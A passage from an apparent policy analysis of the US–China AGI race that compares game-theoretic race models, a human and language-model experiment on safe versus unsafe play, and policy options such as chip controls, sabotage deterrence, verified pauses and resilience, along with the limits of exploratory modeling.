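Here k is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a is how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it, and h is hostility or ambition that does not depend on the rival's arms. If a is greater than k, each country's arms level settles at h/(a − k). With h = 1 and a = 0.6, that level is 10 when k is 0.5 and 20 when k is 0.55. At k = 0.6 arms levels never settle, so a small error in measuring k can lead an analyst to mistake an endless race for a stable balance, or the reverse.

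Smith explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson did not specify what the model referred to. Researchers could therefore apply it widely, but to estimate or test it they had to add their own interpretation, such as whether the variable M means total spending or a stock of missiles. Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes studies that looked for an arms race in Indian and Pakistani military spending and reached conflicting results.

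Decades of budget data from two nuclear rivals have not settled the question, so a few years of AI spending will not settle it either. Analysts can still apply the idea of a partial reaction to AI. They could add a response rule in which China matches some fraction of each American increase in computing power, and estimate the fraction as data come in. A correlation would not prove that China was reacting, though, since both countries might be responding to the same technical breakthrough.

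### Predictions that come due before AGI

Race models also have implications for the years before AGI arrives, and these differ:

- In the safety contest with public capabilities, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks.
- In the repeated RAND game, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.
- In the moratorium game, a laggard may keep racing after the frontrunner pauses.
- In Tan's model, evidence that a catastrophe would be more severe does not delay deployment.

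Analysts should write down each model's predictions in advance, with a date and a measure for each prediction. A prediction that all the models share does not help analysts choose between them. If one model assigns an event an 80 percent chance and another assigns it 40 percent, observing the event doubles the odds in favour of the first model over the second.

A model's variables can be hard to measure. The safety contest, for example, has a safety level between 0 and 1, which an analyst might measure by the number of days a laboratory spends testing a new system. If testing time did not fall as the lead shrank, the model could be wrong, or testing time could be a bad measure of the safety level. Some predictions will also be about situations that never occur. If no frontrunner pauses, researchers would need an experiment to learn how a laggard responds to a pause.

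### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han did something similar with the SAFE and UNSAFE race that Han had earlier modeled in a population of developers. Online participants played in pairs, each representing a company, and both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned it more in that round whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

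The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338.

In an evolutionary model of the game, players copy successful strategies. The next table gives the model's precise predictions at its main setting, as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

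| Maximum risk | Expected earnings each, both always Safe | Expected earnings each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

At 60 percent, the model predicts Unsafe play even though both players would earn more by staying Safe, because a player who always stays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns only about 5. At 90 percent, it predicts that Unsafe play will almost vanish, but it did not. A noisier version comes closer to the data, but Fernández Domingos and Han fitted it to those same data, so the match is not an independent test.

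The data did not support either of the experiment's two preregistered hypotheses. The researchers had expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They had also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict behaviour in the race.

The researchers added the 10 percent condition later because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. People chose Unsafe more often in that condition, although one caption in the paper mistakenly says the opposite. This result only weakly supports the revised model, because the groups played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. In regressions that included nationality and other characteristics, the maximum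 risk had no statistically significant effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns and found that people tended to follow their rival's last move. For someone who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

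People also took more risks when they were behind, but this result is less robust. It applies when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is significant only if the analysis includes each person's first move (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). After a player chooses Unsafe, the estimated effect slightly reverses. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

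### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, put seven language models into the same race in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human rate was 56 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent, but its choices followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in the predictions for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A researcher who compared only averages would have missed this difference and been wrong about how the AI player responds to a more cautious rival.

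Each language model also varied less than the people did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into 11 patterns, all of which occurred among the human participants. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two of these patterns. It chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it resembled the calculating players of a formal model more than the human participants did. Agreement between a race model and an AI player is therefore poor evidence about people, let alone governments.

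Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, while people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played. An analyst who gives AI players a personality may be measuring little more than the effect of that instruction.

A plausible move also does not show that a player understands the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a separate audit, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but researchers should check before interpreting a model's moves as strategy.

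### Are online participants any guide to states?

Governments have specialists, rival departments and months to decide, and they have far more at stake than the experiment's £2. Students would be no better a substitute for them. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, so it resembled a company's failed product more than a catastrophe that harms both countries. It would therefore be a mistake to use the experiment's 56 percent as the chance that China accelerates.

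The experiment can still test a theory's assumptions, such as that competitors weigh risks and payoffs. If people who can see all the payoffs on a screen respond to their rival's last move instead, anyone who applies the theory to governments needs a reason to think governments are different. One possible reason is that officials can hire people to do the calculations. If the theory succeeds in the laboratory, applying it to states would also require other evidence. Researchers could test how well the results generalize by repeating the experiment with officials, with teams instead of individuals, and with a setback that hurts both sides.

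In the meantime, analysts can use the results to question their response rules. The matching rule, under which holding is always the better choice, assumes that China always copies the American choice. If China instead reacted as weakly as the participants did, and accelerated half the time when the United States held, it would accelerate 65 percent of the time when the United States accelerated, because the odds would be 1.8 times as high.

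Holding is then better only if c is more than about 1.7 times g, which is true in 58 percent of futures. The smaller estimate from the preregistered type of analysis lowers that share to 55 percent. The starting figure of one half is an assumption, but the exercise shows that the case for holding depends heavily on how reliably China would match.

### What to measure first

More data would not always improve a decision. Suppose China best-responds and researchers learn that x is exactly 0.275, the middle of its range. The share of futures in which g exceeds c would still be 24.75 percent, because that share depends on the average of 0.5 − x, which has not changed. The United States would be as uncertain as before about which game it was in.

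By contrast, knowing that c exceeds 40, the highest possible g in the ensemble, would be enough to choose holding. No value of x or A − B would be enough on its own.

Analysts can compare possible measurements by calculating how much each would improve the average payoff. Without further information, the United States should hold, because holding beats accelerating by 18.2 points on average. A measurement has value in this calculation only if some result would make accelerating the better choice.

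| What the United States learns | Results that would change the choice | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | None | 0 |
| A − B alone | None | 0 |
| Both, and therefore g | g above about 29 | 0.4 |
| c alone | c below about 13 | 2.1 |
| All three | g above c | 4.5 |

Learning c alone is worth about five times as much as learning both of the other inputs. A study that found only whether c was above or below 13 would be worth the full 2.1 points. If a catastrophe is a loss of 360 for each country, as assumed earlier, 13 corresponds to an added risk of about 3.7 percentage points. The values of c derived from expert surveys fall on both sides of 13, so whether c is above or below it is still unknown.

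Finding that c is above 40 shows no gain in the table because the United States would already be holding. But it would matter a lot to officials who wanted to accelerate or who disagreed about x. The gains are also calculated with every future weighted equally, so they can guide research priorities but don't forecast what the research would achieve.

The priorities change if China's response rule is also unknown. If China is equally likely to always accelerate, match, or best-respond, learning which rule it follows is worth 4.1 points, compared with 1.2 for learning c.

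Researchers should therefore first seek evidence about how China would respond, then evidence about whether acceleration adds much danger. Laboratories could help with the second question by recording how many serious faults they find in the last weeks of testing, since they might miss those faults on a faster schedule.

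## Which competition policies hold up across race structures

Learning how China would respond could take years, and officials will have to choose policies before then. The published race models show roughly where each of the five candidate policies works and where it fails. Comparing them falls short of a full RDM analysis, because the models come from separate studies with different inputs and few of the modelers tested these policies directly. The comparison therefore relies on other authors' arguments to fill some of the gaps and on inference to fill the rest.

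### Accelerate

The usual argument for accelerating is that China will race regardless of what the United States does. If that is true, accelerating beats holding in every future in the running ensemble.

A second argument is that speed could make the race less dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is in the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the nuclear powers led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten that period, if governments could follow each other's progress through signs such as published evaluations and computing use.

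Her argument adds a cost that the RAND race model leaves out. Let w be the yearly cost of ambiguity to each country and y the number of years that racing saves. If both countries race instead of holding, each gains wy and loses c, so racing is better for both when:

wy > c

At c = 10, racing is worthwhile only if ambiguity does more than 2.5 points of harm a year when racing saves four years, or more than 10 when it saves only one. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a lot of ambiguity for racing to remove. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, racing can save very little time.

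Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that allows them to relax their safeguards if others do. Outside experts had days or weeks to test new models in 2025, while two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. This evidence is about companies, but it supports the assumption in most race models that competition makes developers less careful.

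The safety contest partly supports Kreps on transparency. If two teams that know only their own capabilities reveal them to each other, the chance of disaster stays the same when enmity is 1 and falls when enmity is 0.5. Transparency can therefore make a race less harmful, but racing is still worse than both teams taking full precautions, which would prevent all disasters.

In other structures too, what is best for one country differs from what is best for both. In the moratorium game, if two evenly matched states think losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good (K = 3), each expects 0.50 if both pause and −0.03 if both race. A state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.19, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival, even though both states would do better if both paused. In Tan's deployment game, with an AGI worth 60 and the other numbers as before, a country loses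 30 by deploying first and 50 by following.

This policy fails when the rival would have held back if unprovoked. Under the matching rule, an actor avoids this by accelerating only after its rival does, but this requires reliable detection of the rival's acceleration.

### Restrict the rival's chips

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends keeping American technology and resources from helping China develop AI. On this view, a wider lead gives the United States more security and time.

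A simple extension of the RAND model supports the first half of that claim. Suppose controls add 0.1 to the American chance of winning, whatever the two countries choose. With A − B = 80, the United States gains 8 points and China loses 8. But each country still gains 16 from accelerating, so the controls improve the American position without slowing the race.

In the safety contest, a longer lead makes the winner more careful, so the effect of American controls on safety depends on who is ahead. If China led by 0.2 and the controls cut its lead to 0.05, the winner's safety level would fall from 20 to 5 percent when enmity is 1.

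The most awkward result comes from the moratorium game, where a moderate lead can be worse than none. Roussel and colleagues' formulas produce these outcomes at K = 3, with their other main settings unchanged.

| US lead | What the two states do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.12 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.13 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | US pauses, China races | 6% |
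| 0.5 | US pauses, China races | 0.4% |

If the United States leads by 0.13, it is not far enough ahead to pause alone, and China has too little chance of winning to be satisfied with a pause. With a lead of 0.5, the United States would almost certainly win even if it paused. Nobody knows how to convert a number of chips into a lead on this scale, so officials cannot tell how large a lead they would end up with.

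The problem would disappear if both states thought losing control was more than about 4.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, because China would then pause in reply to an American pause at any lead. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize could also remove it. At a lead of 0.2, a share of a little over 12 percent of the value of a safe win makes mutual pausing the only equilibrium. With the same share, evenly matched states could either both pause or both race. So in this model chip controls and prize-sharing work better together than either does alone, although it may be hard to negotiate a share with a country while cutting off its chips.

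Controls also lose their effect if catching up is easy. Sullivan and Feldman mention that a developer can catch up by training on older hardware or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one.

### Threaten sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, with methods ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Each state would know this and hold back, much as nuclear powers do under mutual assured destruction. MAIM is appealing because it requires no trust. It could also help where the other policies struggle, for instance by stopping a laggard from racing while the frontrunner pauses.

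Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, wrote a critique for RAND, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sets out its main objections:

- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
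- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it.
- Each side would watch the other so nervously that a misreading could start a war.

The second objection is the most damaging, as the RAND model shows. Let f be the damage an attack does to its victim, q the chance that a country suffers one if it accelerates, and m the chance that it suffers one by mistake while holding. The threat deters a country from accelerating alone when:

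(q − m)f > g − c

With g = 16 and c = 10, the left side must exceed 6. If intelligence detects 80 percent of crash programmes and gives false alarms 20 percent of the time, f must be more than 10. If China hides its work and detection falls to 40 percent, with the same false alarm rate, f must be more than 30. If an attack is equally likely either way, no amount of damage deters a crash programme, because holding back doesn't reduce the risk of attack.

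Mistaken attacks do harm even when deterrence works. At f = 10, two countries that both hold lose 2 points each to mistaken attacks, leaving each with 58, which is still better than the 50 each would get if both accelerated. But if more than about 5.6 percent of attacks lead to a war in which each country loses 360 points, the loss used earlier for a catastrophe, the threat of attack leaves both countries worse off than the race it prevents.

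Tan gives a different reason to doubt the nuclear analogy. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the earlier numbers for the deployment game, the prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike rises from 120 to 1,020 as damage rises from 100 to 1,000. The prize needed to justify deploying AGI first stays at 20, because waiting protects nobody if the rival deploys. Sabotage would therefore have to come before deployment, which again requires knowing when deployment is near.

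If both sides can carry out such threats, they may end up sabotaging each other, the outcome Root found. Better intelligence and agreed channels for checking alarms would reduce the danger. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project. The rehearsal could at least show how officials would handle ambiguous evidence.

### Beliefs that make an attack likelier

A government may be tempted to launch a preventive strike even if it hasn't adopted MAIM. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework for when that temptation is strong. The newsletter Import AI quotes the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which lists four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it,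 and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable.

The sabotage version of the RAND model already contains three of them. An attack pays when d(A − B) > h, where d is the improvement in the attacker's chance of winning and h is the cost. To include the fourth, let i be the probability that leaders give to a conflict happening anyway. If an early attack only brings forward a cost they expect to pay in any case, the condition becomes:

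d(A − B) > (1 − i)h

With A − B = 80, d = 0.1 and h = 12, an attack is worthwhile only if leaders put the probability of conflict above one third.

In the RAND analysis, the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. All of these beliefs raise A − B. Similarly, Predd and colleagues report that players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

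People who brief policymakers face a dilemma, according to Import AI, because telling leaders how powerful AI could become might prepare them for it but might also make them more willing to attack.

Karl Mueller says in the Perry World House volume that a decision to attack depends on what leaders believe, and they could overestimate or underestimate the military advantage of an AI lead. James Fearon argues in the same volume that even a large lead in AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival, because no one could test a disarming first strike and the defender has many ways to frustrate it. His argument would be weaker in a hypothetical OpenAI describes, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines might no longer be able to hide.

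Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups, which change different terms in the condition above. Hardening and hiding AI facilities lowers d. A credible threat to retaliate raises h, although it works badly against covert attacks. Reassurance lowers i, and sharing the technology lowers A − B.

### Agree on a verified mutual pause

Of the five policies, only a pause can remove the danger from racing altogether while it lasts. In the RAND model, a pause is stable without a penalty in about 75 percent of futures. In the moratorium game, evenly matched states can sustain one if K is at least 1.6. Among SAFE and UNSAFE developers, enforced safety helps when the risk of a setback is neither very low nor very high.

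Tan's game is the exception. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Verification helps early on because a country that knows its rival cannot deploy for years has no need to hurry. Near the end it can backfire, since a trailing country that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

In the same model, a pause that simply expires would be followed by a stronger incentive to race. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If that chance is now 50 percent, doubling the research time raises it to 75 percent. For an AGI worth 60, this cuts the two countries' combined expected loss from 80 to 15. But a safer AGI is also more tempting to deploy, and the value at which each country would deploy first falls from 20 to about 13.

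Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing. The share required is about 45 percent in Tan's game, compared with 12 percent in the moratorium game. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether a race is already under way.

Agreements to limit AI development would be hard to verify in practice. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would need extensive access to each country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as distinct hardware. That could make military systems easier to monitor, but it would not show whether a civilian laboratory had paused development.

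Some people expect a smaller AI disaster to frighten governments into a pause, but a plan that depends on this works only under one race structure. In the RAND model, such a warning shot could lead to a pause if it raised both governments' estimates of c from 10 to 20, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Tan predicts that warning shots would fail because the winner would still take everything.

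### Build security and resilience

Two proposals from RAND are meant to make the outcome of the race matter less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever path AI takes and keep its later options open, not to win the race or slow it.

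Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare infrastructure and the public for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. He would therefore protect AI systems and the means of retaliating rather than threaten to strike.

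*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues on economic grounds that a country's advantage depends on what it earns from AI minus the damage from accidents and misuse. If the leader earns 10 a year and loses 4 to such incidents, while a rival starts two years later and earns the same but loses only 2, the rival's total net gain matches the leader's eight years after the leader started.

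Resilience reduces damage in every structure that includes damage, but in several of them it also weakens the reason for restraint. The security investment described earlier lowers the shared cost, c, by 4 points. If c is 18 and g is 16, mutual holding is stable because c exceeds g. After the investment, the United States faces a cost of 14 and gains 2 by accelerating alone. Across the ensemble, the share of futures in which the United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does, rises from 24.75 to 32.75 percent.

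In the moratorium game, evenly matched states might either pause or race when the harm from losing control is K = 3. Each expects 0.50 from a pause and −0.03 from a race. Halving the harm to K = 1.5 makes a race the only equilibrium, and each state then expects 0.20. Reducing the harm through resilience alone therefore raises their expected payoff only if the chance of achieving a pause was below about 43 percent. Similarly, among SAFE and UNSAFE developers, lowering the risk of a setback from 80 to 70 percent removes developers' own incentive to be careful if cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast.

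None of this applies in Tan's game, where the harm from a catastrophe does not affect when countries deploy. Reducing that harm from 100 to 60 cuts each country's expected loss from 50 to 30 without leading any country to deploy sooner. Resilience is therefore safest to pursue alone when a race is already under way. If a pause is still possible, the government should pursue the two together and reduce the loss from coming second. In the RAND example at c = 18, raising B from 20 to above 30 would make mutual holding stable again.

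This policy assumes that AI advances gradually and unevenly, and it is most likely to fail if that assumption is wrong. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, without a moment when one side gains total dominance. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique of AGI Rideout, objects that self-improving AI might pull ahead so quickly that riding out the transition only postpones defeat. METR's time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, which gives that objection some weight, although faster progress on software tasks does not necessarily mean faster gains in national power. Mazarr's requirement to keep up in AI development is a partial hedge against this risk.

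The critique also warns that Beijing might read the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a breakout. Public commitments and advance notice could help, but only if China believed them. Much work also remains. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

### Comparing the policies

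The letters in the table show where each result comes from. An M means a published model gives the result once an analyst translates the policy into the model's inputs. An A means an author argues for the result. An I marks an inference that needs an assumption the model does not contain. A dash means the model cannot be used to test the policy without major changes.

| Policy | RAND race model | Safety contest | SAFE and UNSAFE race | Moratorium game | Tan's deployment game | Root's sabotage games |
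|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Works if g > c or China races anyway (M) | High risk of disaster (M) | Works if setbacks are unlikely (M) | Best reply to a racing rival, but bad for both (M) | Best reply, often at a loss (M) | Invites sabotage (I) |
| Restrict chips | Helps the US, but does not slow the race (I) | Helps if the US leads (M) | – | Moderate lead can prevent a pause (M) | Buys time, then risks a final sprint (I) | Gives China more reason to attack (I) |
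| Threaten sabotage | Works if false alarms are rare (I) | – | – | Could restrain a laggard (I) | Too late after deployment (A) | Both sides attack and lose (M) |
| Verified pause | Works if c > g or cheating brings a penalty (M) | Prevents disaster, but tempts both to cheat (M) | Helps at medium risk (M) | Works if K is high enough (M) | Works early, then risks a final sprint (A) | Possible as shared dangers build up (M) |
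| Security and resilience | Cuts losses, but weakens restraint (I) | Helps if losing matters less (I) | Cuts losses, but weakens care (I) | Cuts losses, but can prevent a pause (M) | Cuts losses (M) | Makes attacks less useful (I) |

Half of the 30 cells come from published models, and ten of those 15 are in the rows for accelerating and pausing, the choices modelers usually study. Sabotage has the least evidence. The columns also share assumptions and do not deserve equal weight, so counting the favourable cells in a row would not measure a policy's robustness.

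The case for accelerating depends mostly on whether China would hold back if the United States did. The case for sabotage depends on how well intelligence agencies can tell a crash programme from ordinary research, and the case for chip controls depends on the size of the lead they create. Officials who are unsure of the relevant answer should treat these three as conditional policies.

Resilience and preparation for a pause seem more likely to be useful in most race structures, although resilience can undermine restraint by making an AI accident less harmful. Protecting laboratories and data centres from attack is the safest form of resilience because it lowers the gain from sabotage without having this effect. Protecting them from theft, however, can restart a race that copying had made pointless. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) reached a similar kind of conclusion in *Building a U.S. National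 Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, where they compared six archetypal strategies and recommended starting with several "no-regret steps".

Prize-sharing fixes more failures than any of the five levers, though it is not one of them. It makes cheating on a pause less attractive, discourages the final sprint in Tan's game, and gives a laggard behind chip controls a reason to stop. It also reduces the expected shift in power that makes preventive attack tempting. Changing leaders' beliefs could achieve some of this more easily, without a treaty. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, which might not work. If leaders in both capitals came to agree, they would see a smaller gap between first and second prize.

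A pause and resilience also offset each other's weaknesses. The pause's inspections and penalties restore the restraint that resilience weakens, and resilience limits the damage if the other side cheats. If China is certain to race, accelerating with strong defences is the better combination.

Chip controls and threats of sabotage work badly together because each makes a preventive attack more likely. The controls raise China's fear of a permanent shift in power, and the threats make conflict look inevitable.

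## Does exploring many models remove the arbitrariness of one?

Analysts chose the race models in that comparison and decided how to translate each policy into them. In the running example, they also chose the ranges, the sampling, the definition of failure and the criterion. A critic can therefore object that exploratory modeling has only moved the arbitrariness elsewhere. A single run of the RAND race model needs four numbers that nobody has measured. That example's ensemble needs six (two ends for each of three ranges), plus a fixed value for B, a way of spacing values within each range, an assumption that the inputs are unrelated and an assumption about China. None of these is better supported by evidence than x = 0.3 was.

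A large number of runs can also hide the problem. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that several hundred scenarios can look exhaustive, even though no study can explore all the uncertainty. They add that the most influential unknowns may be ones no input can represent. They are writing about energy planning, but 10,000 runs of a race model could give the same false impression.

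### How far the assumptions move the results

The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time in the running ensemble. The regrets come from comparing hold with accelerate when China might do either.

| Change | Futures in which g exceeds c | Largest regret, hold | Largest regret, accelerate | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.75% | 40 | 49.5 | Hold |
| c runs from 0 to 100 | 12.4% | 40 | 99.5 | Hold |
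| c runs from 0 to 30 | 40.8% | 40 | 29.5 | Accelerate |
| A − B runs from 10 to 130 | 31.5% | 52 | 49.5 | Accelerate |
| c runs from 1 to 50 on a logarithmic scale | 57% | 40 | 49.5 | Hold |
| c rises in step with A − B | 9.7% | 40 | 45 | Hold |

The share ranges from about 10 to 57 percent across the rows, and the recommended policy changes twice, even though no row adds new information about AI.

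An analyst could defend any of these rows. The highest value of c derived earlier from expert survey medians was 28.8, which would justify stopping at 30. The 15 percent risk in the moratorium game implied a c of 54, which would justify going well past 50.

Spacing the values evenly is no more neutral than the choice of ranges. It puts 80 percent of the values of c above 10. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same weight, so there are as many futures with c between 1 and 7 as between 7 and 50. Someone who has no idea how large the danger is could reasonably choose either scale. The last row is an extreme version of Abraham and colleagues' idea that bigger prizes may bring bigger dangers.

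Minimax regret is especially sensitive to the choice of futures because it depends on so few of them. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports that most robustness measures are sensitive to scenarios in which a system does badly, so a small minority of scenarios can strongly influence the result. In the original ensemble, the largest regret from accelerating comes from a single corner.

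### What water planners found

Water planners have tested this problem on real cases. Many assumed "scenario neutrality". *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, by Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), defines this as the idea that a policy's robustness does not depend on how analysts generate the scenarios, as long as they sample evenly over a wide enough range.

In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) checked this in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of people and organisations hold rights to limited water. They ran the same kind of analysis on four sets of scenarios: one sampled evenly around recent history, one based on climate projections, one based on reconstructions of the distant past, and one sampled evenly over a range wide enough to cover the other three.

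The four sets led to different conclusions about which users were most robust and which factors mattered most. According to a summary in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, both the distribution of shortages and the choice of what to monitor could vary starkly.

That second result matters for AI signposts. Earlier, learning c was worth about five times as much as learning both x and A − B. But if the range of c had been 20 to 22, learning it would have been worth nothing, and the research priorities would have reversed.

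In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) used a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. Changing the scenarios had a large effect on each policy's robustness score but a fairly small one on how the policies ranked. That result comes from one hypothetical lake, however, and rankings have changed in other cases. The paper cites a study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide one. Ciullo and colleagues found that rankings of flood measures on the Po River in Italy also changed. A robustness score therefore means little outside the set of scenarios that produced it, and a ranking may not hold under a different set.

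In *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, Reed (2020) concludes from the Colorado work, which he co-authored, that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. He recommends that analysts also explore different experimental designs.

Ciullo and colleagues have a cheap way to do part of this without new runs. They give each existing future a weight:

weight = density under the new belief / density in the original sample

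Suppose an official thinks c is as likely to be below 10 as above it. In the ensemble, c is below 10 in only a fifth of the futures, so each of those gets a weight of 2.5 and each of the others gets 0.625. This raises the weighted share of futures in which g exceeds c from 24.75 to about 45 percent. Reweighting cannot widen a range, because it applies only to futures that were already run.

### When agreement between models is evidence

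Another defence is that a conclusion deserves belief if very different models all lead to it. Levins (1966) made the classic case in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model of a complex system contains simplifications, and a result from one model might come from those simplifications. Levins called a result a robust theorem if several models with different simplifications share it.

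His example was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He reached this conclusion with a model of two distinct habitats, a model of a continuous range of environments and a simple genetic model.

He also gave an example of an untrustworthy result that two models shared. In both a basic growth equation and a system of many predators and prey, species that breed faster have smaller average populations. But in both models the breeding rate also controls how quickly an overcrowded population crashes, which nobody had intended. Adding outside predators to the basic equation can reverse the result. The race models that end when the first competitor succeeds could be misleading in the same way.

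*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober 1993) rejected the whole approach. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) lays out their argument. A theorist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. A shared conclusion must be true only in the first case. Every race model is literally false, since real governments make more than one or two kinds of choice. The conclusion would still hold if one model were right about whatever the conclusion depends on, but nobody can show that before a race has finished.

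Agreement among models could also be informative if their errors are independent. Suppose a model would reach a certain conclusion 90 percent of the time if it were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. Starting from even odds, one model that reaches the conclusion raises its probability to 64 percent, and five that agree, with independent errors, raise it to 95 percent. If the other four agree only because they share the first one's key assumption, the probability stays at 64 percent. If all five would have reached the conclusion whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50 percent.

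The support for prize-sharing is close to that last case, because most of the models assume that countries race for the gap between first and second prize. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains more generally that simplifying assumptions can produce similar errors when they are not independent. It also accepts Margherita Harris's objection that one well-known definition of independence fails in exactly the cases where models agree. As Harris describes, philosophers still dispute whether such agreement can confirm anything.

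In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examined what scientists can infer when the climate models of the time agree on an interesting hypothesis about the future. None of the arguments she considered showed that the hypothesis was likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it was more secure. Climate models include well-tested physics, and modelers can compare them with a long record of observations. Race models have neither advantage, so agreement among them deserves even less weight.

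Weisberg rescues something more modest. He treats a robust theorem as a conditional statement that connects a cause the models share with a result they share. His example concerns a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the average ratio of predators to prey is:

rb/m

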